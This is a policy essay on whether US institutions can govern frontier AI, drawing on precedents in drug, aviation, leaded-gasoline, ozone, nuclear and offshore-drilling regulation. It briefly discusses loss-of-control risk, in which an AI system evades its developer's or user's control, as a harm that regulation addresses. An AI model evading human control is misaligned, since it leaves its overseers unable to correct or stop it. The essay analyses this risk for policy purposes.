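# Can political leadership and regulation govern advanced AI in the United States?

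## What would it take to govern advanced AI, and who in the United States could do it?

AI governance is the laws, institutions and company practices that shape how people build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Much of the American debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the firms that build them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes general-purpose models as able to do many different tasks, such as writing text, producing images or operating a computer, while more specialized systems do one job. Developers make general-purpose models by running huge quantities of data through a network of adjustable connections until the network picks up the patterns. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

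The expense of developing advanced AI keeps the field small. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *AI Chip Users* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI are the developers with the most computing power. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Having so few developers is convenient for a government. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that rules aimed at the largest training runs would burden very few companies, because only a few can carry out such runs, and they can do so only once or twice a year.

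A rule that binds only the leading American firms may delay some dangers by only months. Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, which leaves a good deal for others to build with. Epoch AI also found in October 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models in cyber ability by six or seven months.

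### The harms in question

The most familiar worry is that people will misuse AI. Bengio and colleagues report that in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in their attacks. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

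A more disputed danger is loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence from before December 2025, judged that AI systems could not yet do this but were improving in the abilities it would take. Reckless deployment happens when a firm under pressure from competitors releases a model before it understands what the model can do. It is less a separate harm than the way the others reach the public.

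California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

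### Who holds which power

Congress has the widest reach. It can pass statutes that bind every developer in the country, set an agency's budget, and call executives to testify. Its statutes are also harder to undo than executive orders. A new president can revoke a predecessor's orders at once but cannot repeal or amend a statute alone, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump “Undo”?*, which draws on research for Congress.

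The president can act faster than Congress because an executive order, a written instruction to federal agencies, needs no vote. *Executive Orders* (Richards 2021) explains that an order has legal effect only if it rests on a power that the Constitution or Congress has given the president, that courts can review it, and that a later president can undo it. Presidents also appoint the heads of agencies, set conditions on what the government buys, and use the emergency and export powers that Congress has delegated to them. On June 12, 2026, the federal government issued an export-control directive that blocked people without US citizenship from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study of frontier AI laws by the think tank CSIS.

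Agencies write detailed rules under statutes, inspect firms and bring cases against them. The agency most directly involved with frontier AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests models by agreement with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Courts decide whether a president, an agency or a state has exceeded its powers, and they hear claims for damages, but only after someone sues. States can legislate for the health and safety of their residents under the police power. California, New York and Illinois have used it to regulate frontier AI, while Congress has passed no general law on the subject.

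Federal law can override state law. This is called preemption, and it follows from the clause of the Constitution that makes federal law supreme. Suppose Ohio forbids developers to release a model until a state laboratory has tested whether it could help someone make pathogens. If Congress then requires developers to publish their own test results and expressly bars states from adding requirements on model testing, Ohio can no longer enforce its law.

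If Congress left that bar out, a developer could still sue. According to *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a court would ask whether Congress has regulated the subject so thoroughly that it left states no room, whether a firm can obey both laws, and whether Ohio's law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. A developer could obey both laws by waiting for the laboratory and then publishing, so the case would probably depend on whether Congress had wanted quick releases. Supporters of preemption want one national standard and value the expertise of federal agencies. Opponents want states to be free to experiment, and think state lawmakers answer more directly to voters.

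Only Congress can preempt state legislation, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Executive Order on AI*, so a president cannot do it by executive order. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws therefore relies on pressure. It sets up a task force to sue states and authorizes agencies to withhold federal funds, according to The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* (2026).

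### From promises to the power to halt

An effective constraint is a rule or power that changes what a developer does when safety conflicts with its interests. Firms take many precautions anyway because customers dislike products that fail, so those precautions are little evidence that anyone is governing the firms. The available instruments range from weak to strong, depending mainly on what happens to a firm that refuses to comply.

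A firm that refuses to make a voluntary commitment, or breaks one, faces bad publicity but no legal penalty for the breach itself. Twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that such frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits. Companies sometimes keep their promises, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it kept Mythos from general release because of the model's skill at finding security flaws. But no authority could have compelled that choice, as CSIS points out, and another company might have chosen differently.

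A disclosure duty requires a firm to publish or report what it knows. Under the California act, a large developer that fails to make a required disclosure, misleads the public or ignores its own published safety framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can pursue. Anthropic spent $1 million on computing and infrastructure about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Repeated violations would raise the total penalty, but hardly enough to decide whether a firm releases a major product, so publicity probably does more than the fine to make firms comply.

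A mandatory audit requires a developer to let an independent outside body check its safety claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors examine both the developer's technical systems and how the company is run. A developer that denies the auditor access breaks the law and faces the statutory penalty. If it cooperates, it may still be free to release its model after a damning report, unless another rule forbids the release. Illinois legislators kept an audit requirement in their frontier AI bill, while California and New York legislators dropped theirs.

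Liability law lets people harmed by a model, or a state acting for them, sue the developer afterward, and a court can order the developer to pay. A firm that ignores the judgment can lose its assets. Because AI is so unpredictable, it is an advantage that liability doesn't require a regulator to foresee the danger. Liability is weaker for very large accidents, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns and victims may struggle to prove which model did the damage.

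Under licensing, a firm may not release a product until the government approves it, and releasing one without a license is an offense even if no one is harmed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would extend licensing to training and make access to the newest chips conditional on joining the scheme, so a firm that refused would have little hardware to train on. The main objection concerns competition. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, warns that licensing could weigh most on developers with fewer resources and leave the market to a handful of rich ones.

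The power to halt lets an authority order a firm to stop training a model or withdraw one already in use. A firm that defies a court-backed order risks contempt proceedings and, eventually, seizure. California's S.B. 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, contained a broadly similar shutdown provision, and CSIS found none in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. But nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so an order to halt has to come before the developer posts the files.

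### Six tests for any constraint

A strong rule overseen by a weak institution may restrain less than a modest rule that is enforced, so it helps to ask the same six questions about every proposal.

The first requirement is legal force, because a firm can drop a promise when keeping it becomes expensive. The executive order of June 2026 does not meet this requirement. It invites developers to share models with federal evaluators and, according to an analysis from the Hoover Institution, expressly states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

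*Coverage* matters because a rule can't reduce the danger from a model it doesn't apply to. California's act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or individual arithmetic steps. By CSIS's count, Epoch AI's public data in May 2026 listed only Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 above that line, and not Mythos. The true number may well be higher, since outsiders have to estimate these figures, but a threshold is a poor one if nobody outside the firm can check it.

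A regulator also needs *information*, since it cannot act on a danger that only the developer knows about. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves. A disclosure rule does not give the regulator enough information when the firm summarizes its own risk assessment and the state has no right to examine the model. California's act comes close to this arrangement, and it also lets firms redact material to protect trade secrets and security.

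The next requirements are *expertise and money*, meaning people who can understand the test results and the funds to pay them. An audit mandate fails if there are too few competent auditors. The EU's Code of Practice for these models lets a provider go without an outside evaluator when it cannot find adequate experts, evidently to allow for such a shortage. California's bill at one stage delayed its audits until 2030, according to the California State Assembly, before legislators removed them altogether.

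*Speed* matters because models change faster than statutes. An earlier version of the California bill would have let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered. Under the final act, a state department makes recommendations once a year and the legislature must pass a new law to adopt them, which is too slow if a smaller model suddenly becomes as capable as the largest.

The last requirement is *independence* from both the regulated firms and political whim, since an official who fears dismissal or hopes for a job in the industry may not enforce the rules. A rule can fail if the president can fire its enforcer at will, as he now can at the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer-protection agency. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may fire the agency's commissioners without cause (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows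 Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). The administration had told Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter only that keeping her was "inconsistent with" its priorities, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). On the same day, the Court left a Federal Reserve governor in office while her case continued, so some agencies may still be able to remain independent.

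A hypothetical statute, the "Frontier Testing Act", shows how the tests work together. It requires any firm that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to give a new office in the Commerce Department access to the model 60 days before release. The office can forbid the release, and a firm that releases the model anyway forfeits all revenue from it. Congress gives the office $20 million a year. The president appoints its director and can dismiss them at any time.

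| Test | How the invented act does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Defiance costs the firm everything it hoped to earn from the model. | Pass |
| Coverage | The act reaches the biggest training runs but misses smaller models of equal ability and models that a firm uses only in-house. | Partial |
| Information | Testers see the finished model, but not the training records or the warnings of employees. | Partial |
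| Expertise and money | $20 million must pay for staff and computing to examine firms that spend billions. | Fail |
| Speed | The 60-day deadline is quick, but only Congress can change the threshold. | Partial |
| Independence | The president can dismiss a director who blocks a favored company's model. | Fail |

The act is written as a licensing law, close to the top of the ladder, but an overworked office would approve most models with little review, and a determined White House could get the rest approved. One bad failure can make a rule ineffective even if it passes every other test, so the results can't be added up into a score. More money would fix the fourth failing. Independence is harder to restore after *Slaughter*, but Congress could also let state attorneys general enforce the act, so that firing one official would not end enforcement.

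### Having the means and using them

The United States *can* govern frontier AI if it has legal authority, officials able to use that authority, and firms within reach. Predicting that it *will* also requires judging that someone is likely to use those means when doing so requires sacrifice. The difference was visible within a single month in 2026, when the same administration cut off foreign users from two models by directive but let firms choose whether to share models with its own testers.

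Officials can have good reason to hesitate. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may lock in rules that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave the public exposed. But waiting also delays building the institutions that regulation would need. Stanford HAI estimates that a licensing scheme would require a dedicated agency and agreed testing standards, which would take months if not years to establish. Until then, a president who became convinced of the danger could quickly sign an order but would have no such agency to carry it out.

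## When has government restrained a dangerous technology?

American governments have regulated medicines, aircraft, gasoline and refrigerants, and each time they had to choose between acting early and waiting for proof. In all four cases the rules cost companies money, most companies obeyed, and the harm fell. These cases were chosen because they succeeded, so they are better evidence of how restraint works than of how often it succeeds.

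### Drug approval

In 1937 a Tennessee company, S. E. Massengill, began selling the new antibacterial drug sulfanilamide as a liquid. It had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical related to antifreeze, without testing whether the mixture was poisonous. More than 100 people died, according to Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981). Massengill's only legal offense was calling the product an "elixir", a word reserved for medicines containing ethanol, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assigned most of its 239 inspectors and chemists to track down the 240 gallons, and they recovered all but the roughly six gallons that caused the deaths.

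A stronger drug bill had sat in Congress for five years. After the deaths, Congress passed it, and President Franklin Roosevelt signed it in June 1938, according to the FDA. Companies now had to give the agency evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. But they could start selling if the FDA raised no objection within 60 days, so a drug could reach the market because a reviewer was slow or timid.

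In September 1960 Frances Kelsey, who had just joined the FDA, received an application from the William S. Merrell Company to sell thalidomide as a sedative. Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved the drug, according to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*. Kelsey and her colleagues found bad translations from German, gaps in the description of the drug's composition and no long-term data. The doctors' reports read more like testimonials than trials, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). Merrell insisted that the drug was safe even for children. Kelsey kept ruling the application incomplete, which restarted the review period each time, until doctors abroad linked thalidomide to severe birth defects in late 1961 and Merrell withdrew its application.

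Kelsey did not know that thalidomide harmed fetuses, but she could still stop it because the law put the burden of proof on the company. An estimated 17 affected babies were born in the United States, compared with more than 10,000 in 46 countries, according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*. Some of the American cases occurred because the law let Merrell give doctors "investigational" samples without approval. An AI licensing law that applied only at public release would similarly fail to cover models that a developer shares with selected customers.

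Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry for more than two years, at first about prices. Drugmakers had fought him with some success until thalidomide ended their resistance. Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments unanimously, and President John F. Kennedy signed them in October 1962, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Keeping watch*. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and a drug was no longer approved automatically if the FDA did not object.

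The economist Sam Peltzman objected that the 1962 amendments kept good drugs from patients. His *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) compared the drugs that companies introduced before and after the change. The number of wholly new drugs fell from an average of 42 a year in 1951–62 to 16 a year in 1963–70, according to Stanford teaching notes that reproduce his figures. He saw no matching fall in the proportion of drugs that were ineffective, so he concluded that patients lost more from missing medicines than they saved on useless ones. He put the net loss at the equivalent of a 5–10% tax on drug purchases. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile, reports that he estimated the preventable sickness and death at $300–400 million a year. His worry applies to any licensing system, because officials get blamed for approving a harmful product, but nobody can name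 the patients who died waiting for a good one.

Peltzman's critics pointed out that drug discovery also slowed in Britain, where controls were looser in the 1960s. It slowed less there, so regulation probably caused only part of the American decline. They also argued that useless drugs were more common than he thought. When the FDA reviewed about 3,400 products that had reached the market before 1962, it judged more than 1,000 of them ineffective. Finally, they noted that Peltzman mainly objected to the requirement to prove effectiveness, whereas Kelsey had used the older power to refuse a drug on safety grounds.

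More funding also removed much of the delay. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and typical approval times fell by about half within a decade. Peltzman was probably right that the amendments caused some deaths as well as preventing others. But the faster approvals after 1992 suggest that a regulator can speed up a great deal without giving up its power to refuse approval.

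### Aviation

Aviation regulation met less opposition at the start. Aircraft makers and would-be airlines supported the Air Commerce Act of 1926, because crashes were scaring away the passengers and investors they needed.

Aircraft certification is licensing in stages. A manufacturer submits a new design to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and uses analysis, ground tests and flight tests to show that it meets published standards. Airlines cannot carry passengers in the aircraft until the FAA certifies the design. The agency also approves the factory, and each individual aircraft needs its own certificate of airworthiness, which the FAA can suspend. Manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on the agency's behalf, an arrangement that failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX.

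A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates crashes. Congress created it in 1967 as an independent agency within the Department of Transportation, according to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*, and took it out of the department in 1974. The board investigated more than 100,000 aviation accidents and incidents in its first three decades, according to TR News. It has no authority to regulate, which is an advantage because its investigators never approved the aircraft and so have no decision of their own to defend.

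The National Transportation Safety Board can recommend safety changes, but only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can require them, which makes change slower. In 1996, a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800, killing all 230 people aboard. The board soon recommended filling the empty space in fuel tanks with nonflammable gas. Airlines objected to the cost, and the FAA did not issue a rule until 2008.

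An airline passenger's risk of dying fell 39-fold, from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22, according to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*. The article also shows the risk falling in every decade between, to 1 in 750,000, 1 in 1.3 million and then 1 in 2.7 million. This pattern looks more like steady learning from accidents than the effect of any one law. But the figures are worldwide, and better engines, radar and simulators also helped, so nobody can say how much of the fall American rules caused.

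### Lead in gasoline

The closest precedent for a deregulatory government tightening a rule is the Reagan administration's decision to tighten limits on lead in gasoline. Refiners had added lead since the 1920s because it was a cheap way to raise octane, which stops engines from knocking. Lead was a known poison, but the Surgeon General gave only seven months to a committee studying the additive, which found no good grounds for a ban. *Applying Cost-Benefit to Past Decisions* (Ackerman, Heinzerling and Massey, 2005) reports that for the next half century the industry answered warnings by demanding proof of harm.

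The Clean Air Act of 1970 let the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict any fuel additive that endangered public health. In 1973 the EPA ordered large refineries to remove about 80% of the lead from their gasoline by 1979. The industry sued, and in 1976 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could act on a significant risk without proving past harm. Oil and additive companies tried to reverse the policy in 1978, 1982 and 1985, according to *Our impact* (2011) by the Environmental Defense Fund, which campaigned against lead.

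Opponents of the limits on lead in gasoline had their best chance when Ronald Reagan took office promising to cut regulation. In August 1981 the White House announced a review of the limits. *Leading the Charge*, by Loeb, says all sides expected the review to loosen them. The following February the EPA proposed a delay for small refiners and asked for comments on relaxing the limits for large ones. EPA administrator Anne Gorsuch reportedly winked when representatives of the additive's manufacturer asked whether she would enforce the existing rules.

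Yet in October 1982 the EPA made the rules stricter. Loeb attributes this partly to public opposition and partly to refiners that had already paid for equipment to make unleaded fuel and did not want their rivals to avoid the expense. A trading scheme made the change easier to accept by letting small refiners that could not afford new equipment buy unused lead allowances from other firms.

The much steeper cut came after Gorsuch resigned in 1983 over a separate scandal. Her successor, William Ruckelshaus, wanted to restore the agency's credibility, and his deputy, Alvin Alm, asked the agency's economists to study further limits. One of them, Albert Nichols, later recalled that Alm hoped to show that its approach to risk was "not just a sophisticated way of saying 'no'" to new rules.

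*Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985) estimated the cost of lowering the limit on lead in leaded gasoline from the existing 1.10 grams per gallon to 0.10 grams. It used a computer model of American refineries to calculate the lowest cost of meeting demand under each limit. The difference was $608 million for 1986.

To estimate the benefits, the economists began with a national survey from the late 1970s that measured lead in people's blood. Blood lead rose and fell with the amount of lead in gasoline, even from season to season, so they could predict how much a cut in gasoline lead would lower blood lead. They calculated that in 1986 the rule would keep 172,000 children from exceeding 25 micrograms per deciliter, the level at which federal health officials recommended further tests and possible treatment.

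A child above that level needed about $900 of medical care on average. Roughly one in five would need three years of part-time remedial teaching, which added an average of $2,600 per child. Multiplying the total of $3,500 by 172,000 children gives about $600 million. The economists priced the other benefits similarly. Drivers, for example, would save $0.0017 a mile on exhausts, spark plugs and oil changes.

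| Effect of the rule in 1986 | Millions of 1983 dollars |
|---|---|
| Children's medical care and schooling | 600 |
| Less pollution from cars whose catalytic converters leaded fuel had ruined | 222 |
| Vehicle maintenance | 914 |
| Fuel economy | 187 |
| Total benefits (after rounding) | 1,924 |
| Cost of refining | 608 |
| Net benefit | 1,316 |

The benefits were about three times the cost. The largest was savings on car maintenance, and the benefits to children alone would have fallen slightly short of the cost. But the economists were cautious in what they counted. They left out brain damage that treatment and teaching could not reverse, and any benefit to children already below the 25-microgram line. They also kept new studies linking lead to high blood pressure out of the case for the rule, because other scientists had not had time to examine them. Including those studies would have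 added $5.9 billion in benefits, mostly by valuing about 5,100 avoided deaths at $1 million each.

Nichols wrote in EPA Journal's *Phasing Down Lead in Gasoline* (1985) that the size of the health gains helped speed up the decision. The EPA lowered the lead limit to 0.50 grams in July 1985 and to 0.10 grams in January 1986, a cut of about 91% in six months. Refiners that cut lead early could save unused allowances for later, which the agency expected to reduce costs by about $200 million.

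The share of young American children with elevated blood lead fell by 98% between the late 1970s and 1999–2002. Less lead in food and paint contributed, but researchers attribute most of the decline to less lead in gasoline, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*. A systematic review, *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, found an association between the two in every country it covered. In *Lead in archived hair documents a decline in lead exposure to humans*, Cerling, Fernandez and Smith (2026) found about 100 times less lead in Utah residents' hair than before the EPA existed. They had only 47 samples, and the closure of nearby smelters also reduced exposure.

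Ackerman and colleagues think the episode makes cost-benefit analysis look better than it should. The economists could link lead in gasoline to lead in blood only because the 1973 rule had already removed so much lead, and the EPA had made that rule without quantifying its benefits. If the EPA had waited for a favorable analysis, it would have lacked the data to do one. This good objection suggests a way out of the evidence dilemma over AI, since modest early rules on testing and reporting could produce the evidence needed to judge stricter ones.

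They also warn that officials hostile to regulation could have chosen less generous methods. The economist Randall Lutter later valued children's health by what parents spend on treatment, and concluded that the EPA had overstated the benefits of reducing lead by perhaps as much as eightfold. If the children's item in the table were divided by eight, the 1985 rule's benefits would still far exceed its costs because of the savings on car repairs. Regulating AI may offer no such side benefit, so a calculation about its risks would depend much more on how officials value rare disasters.

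### The ozone layer

Thomas Midgley, the General Motors engineer who developed leaded gasoline, also developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which blocks ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer and cataracts. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but other uses grew, and manufacturers argued that the science was too uncertain to justify further restrictions. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

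Governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It initially required industrialized countries only to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s, but its design let members strengthen it. Members had to stop trading in CFCs with nonmembers, so a country could not easily profit by refusing to join. Members could also speed up the cuts by a two-thirds vote, provided the majority accounted for at least half of the members' consumption, and the new schedule bound all members without further ratification. In 1990 they agreed to end production of the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for industrialized countries to 1996. Developing countries got more time and, from 1990, financial help.

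DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had long opposed controls, but in 1986 it supported international limits. In March 1988, after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the Northern Hemisphere too, the company promised to stop making CFCs. Its motives were probably mixed. It feared American rules that its foreign rivals would escape, and it had the laboratories to develop replacements, which would sell only if governments took the cheaper CFCs off the market.

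Members of the Reagan administration disagreed about the treaty. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel reportedly suggested hats and sunglasses as an alternative, but the president's Council of Economic Advisers judged that preventing skin-cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost. Reagan, who had recently had skin cancers removed, backed large cuts, and the Senate approved the treaty 83–0.

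Every country has since joined, and together they have phased out about 99% of the chemicals the treaty controls. A United Nations-backed scientific assessment in 2022 projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a similar trade rule, which would limit the newest chips to those who join a licensing scheme. Very few companies can make these chips, which would help, as the small number of CFC producers did. But a copied model can cross a border much more easily than a tank of CFCs can.

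### What random inspections show

In these four cases, other things changed along with the rules, so it is hard to say how much the rules themselves achieved. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) reports a cleaner test. California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. The researchers compared 409 of the inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Because the selection was random, later differences between the groups were probably due to the inspections.

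Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers detected no effect on employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or firm survival. A study of this size could have missed a small effect on jobs, but probably not a large one. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes the same team's later study of a federal program aimed at the most dangerous workplaces, typically those with two to four times the average injury rate. Inspections under that program reduced serious injuries by about 9% over the next five years.

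The same safety laws applied to both groups of firms, so the difference came from the inspections. This is encouraging for proposals to audit AI developers. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because a safety inspector can recognize an unguarded saw, while experts still disagree about how to recognize a dangerously misaligned model from the outside.

### Which of these conditions AI has

Regulators in all four cases could measure the harm, in blood, in the atmosphere or at crash sites. AI partly meets this condition. Evaluators can measure whether a model finds software flaws or helps a novice with a pathogen, and governments can count cyberattacks. Nobody can yet measure the probability that a more capable system will escape human control, so a rule against that danger would have to rest on judgment, as the 1973 lead rule did.

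A visible disaster led Congress to act on medicines, and the Antarctic ozone loss helped persuade governments to act on CFCs. Lead is the exception, because the EPA acted on statistics even though most of the children harmed had no obvious symptoms. Nobody has traced mass deaths to a frontier model as plainly as the FDA traced the deaths of 1937 to a solvent, which makes a strict new statute harder to pass. Waiting for such a disaster would also be riskier with AI, because nobody can collect every copy of an open-weight model as the FDA could collect the remaining 234 gallons of elixir.

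*Substitutes* made restraint easier for companies to accept. Refiners could raise octane without lead, and DuPont could sell coolants other than CFCs. Airlines had no substitute for aircraft, so regulators had to make the aircraft safer. AI developers can sometimes make a model safer while keeping it useful, for instance by training it to refuse requests about pathogens. Harmful cyber abilities are much harder to separate from useful ones, because repairing software takes largely the same skills as attacking it. When Anthropic kept Mythos from general release, it gave up sales of the whole product.

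The condition most clearly missing for AI in the United States is a regulator with the power to block a product on safety grounds. The FDA could refuse a drug, the FAA an aircraft and the EPA a fuel additive, but CAISI cannot refuse an AI model. The export controls that kept Mythos and Fable from foreign users do not give the government general authority to judge whether a model is safe. When Reagan's EPA decided to act on lead, by contrast, it could use authority that Congress had given it 15 years earlier.

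## Why has government oversight failed?

Several of the agencies behind America's worst regulatory failures had the power to block the product that caused the harm. The Atomic Energy Commission could deny a permit for a reactor, and the FAA could ground an aircraft. They held back because they wanted the industry to grow, or because they depended on a company to tell them what was dangerous. A later nuclear regulator, by contrast, restrained its industry so heavily that the public was probably worse off.

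### Promoting and policing the same industry

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies. It made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for making nuclear weapons, promoting commercial reactors and protecting the public from those reactors. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes how the AEC repeatedly put promotion before protection. The AEC tried not to burden utilities because they were reluctant to invest and officials feared losing a "nuclear power race" to the Soviet Union.

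In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. Outside safety advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) reported that they lacked the information to be sure the reactor could run there safely. In June, with the application still pending, AEC chairman Lewis Strauss told Congress that he would attend the groundbreaking on August 8. The AEC refused to show Michigan's governor the advisers' report, and on August 2 it approved construction by three votes to one. Commissioner Harold Vance conceded that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied about safety, but said that waiting might "delay a very important program".

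The permit was conditional, so the company still had to settle the safety questions before it could run the reactor. But a finished reactor is much harder to refuse than a planned one. Part of the fuel melted in 1966, though without harming the public.

Congress responded in 1957 by making the advisers' reports public and requiring hearings on every reactor. Its staff had considered a separate safety agency but thought it would be too hard to recruit qualified people to a body that only regulated.

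The conflict returned as reactors grew. By 1967 experts accepted that a large reactor that lost its cooling water might melt through its containment building, which made the emergency cooling system crucial. The AEC nevertheless moved money from testing these systems to developing breeder reactors. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran small-scale experiments in which about 90% of the emergency water escaped through the simulated break without reaching the core. The model core was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, so the tests did not prove that real systems would fail. But the AEC, which was seeking President Nixon's support for the breeder, tried to keep the results from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it.

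News got out that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had hidden a bad result, and the hearings that followed lasted 135 days. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) reports that President Gerald Ford signed a law in October 1974 that split the AEC in two, and that the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened in January 1975. Four years later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its coolant. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread their instruments and turned it down, and about half the core melted. So the AEC may have been largely right about the equipment, but it had lost its credibility by hiding the bad result. The accident also happened under the new, separate regulator, so separation did not guarantee safety.

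In 1982 the Interior Department created another agency with the same conflict of interest, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and regulated rig safety. A presidential commission later found that the MMS had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling", according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*.

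In 1995 Congress waived royalties on many new deepwater leases, and record lease sales followed. As drilling surged, the agency's budget fell steeply, according to Weaver (2014). Industry and political appointees delayed or blocked its attempts to modernize the safety rules, and the staff who reviewed drilling applications weren't competent to judge the critical equipment. Honigsberg (2011), in *Conflict of Interest That Led to the Gulf Oil Disaster*, adds that the agency granted hundreds of exemptions and let companies draft rules that suited them. The share of deepwater facility inspections that were unannounced fell from about one in nine in 2000 to about one in 80 by 2009, according to the campaign group Oil Change International's *Offshore safety inspections were compromised*.

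On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig, which was drilling for BP, exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion killed 11 workers, and an estimated 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped. The Deepwater Horizon Commission traced the blowout to mistakes by BP and its contractors Halliburton and Transocean, according to Rusch's *Deepwater Horizon Commission Issues Report*. But KUNC's *Oil spill commission regulators were outmatched* (2011) reports that the commission's co-chairman, Bob Graham, also said regulators had been "consistently outmatched".

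The Interior Department broke up the MMS within weeks. Carrigan found in *Reform in Real Time* that the change did little to alter how the staff worked together. The new safety bureau also had too few people. By 2018 it had roughly 130 inspectors for 20,000 inspections a year, or about 150 each, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Eight years after Deepwater Horizon* (2018). The bureau's annual budget was about a third of the cost of the sunken rig.

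### A warning overruled

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the chance that a borrower will default. According to Born's *Deregulation* (2011), the law required most derivatives to trade on exchanges supervised by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) until the early 1990s. In 1993 the CFTC exempted many over-the-counter derivatives (private deals made outside an exchange) between sophisticated firms. Several large losses followed, and Congress's audit office warned of danger to the wider financial system.

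Brooksley Born, who became head of the CFTC in 1996, wanted to ask the public whether those exemptions still made sense. The Project On Government Oversight's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives* published notes of an April 1998 meeting at which she raised the idea. According to the notes, which may not be word for word, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin warned that the financial community was "petrified". Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan worried that the business would move to London.

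Born went ahead with the release in May. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998) asked for comments on matters such as capital, record-keeping and reporting. It changed no rules and stated that the agency had "no preconceived result in mind". Rubin, Greenspan and the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission issued a joint statement against it the same day.

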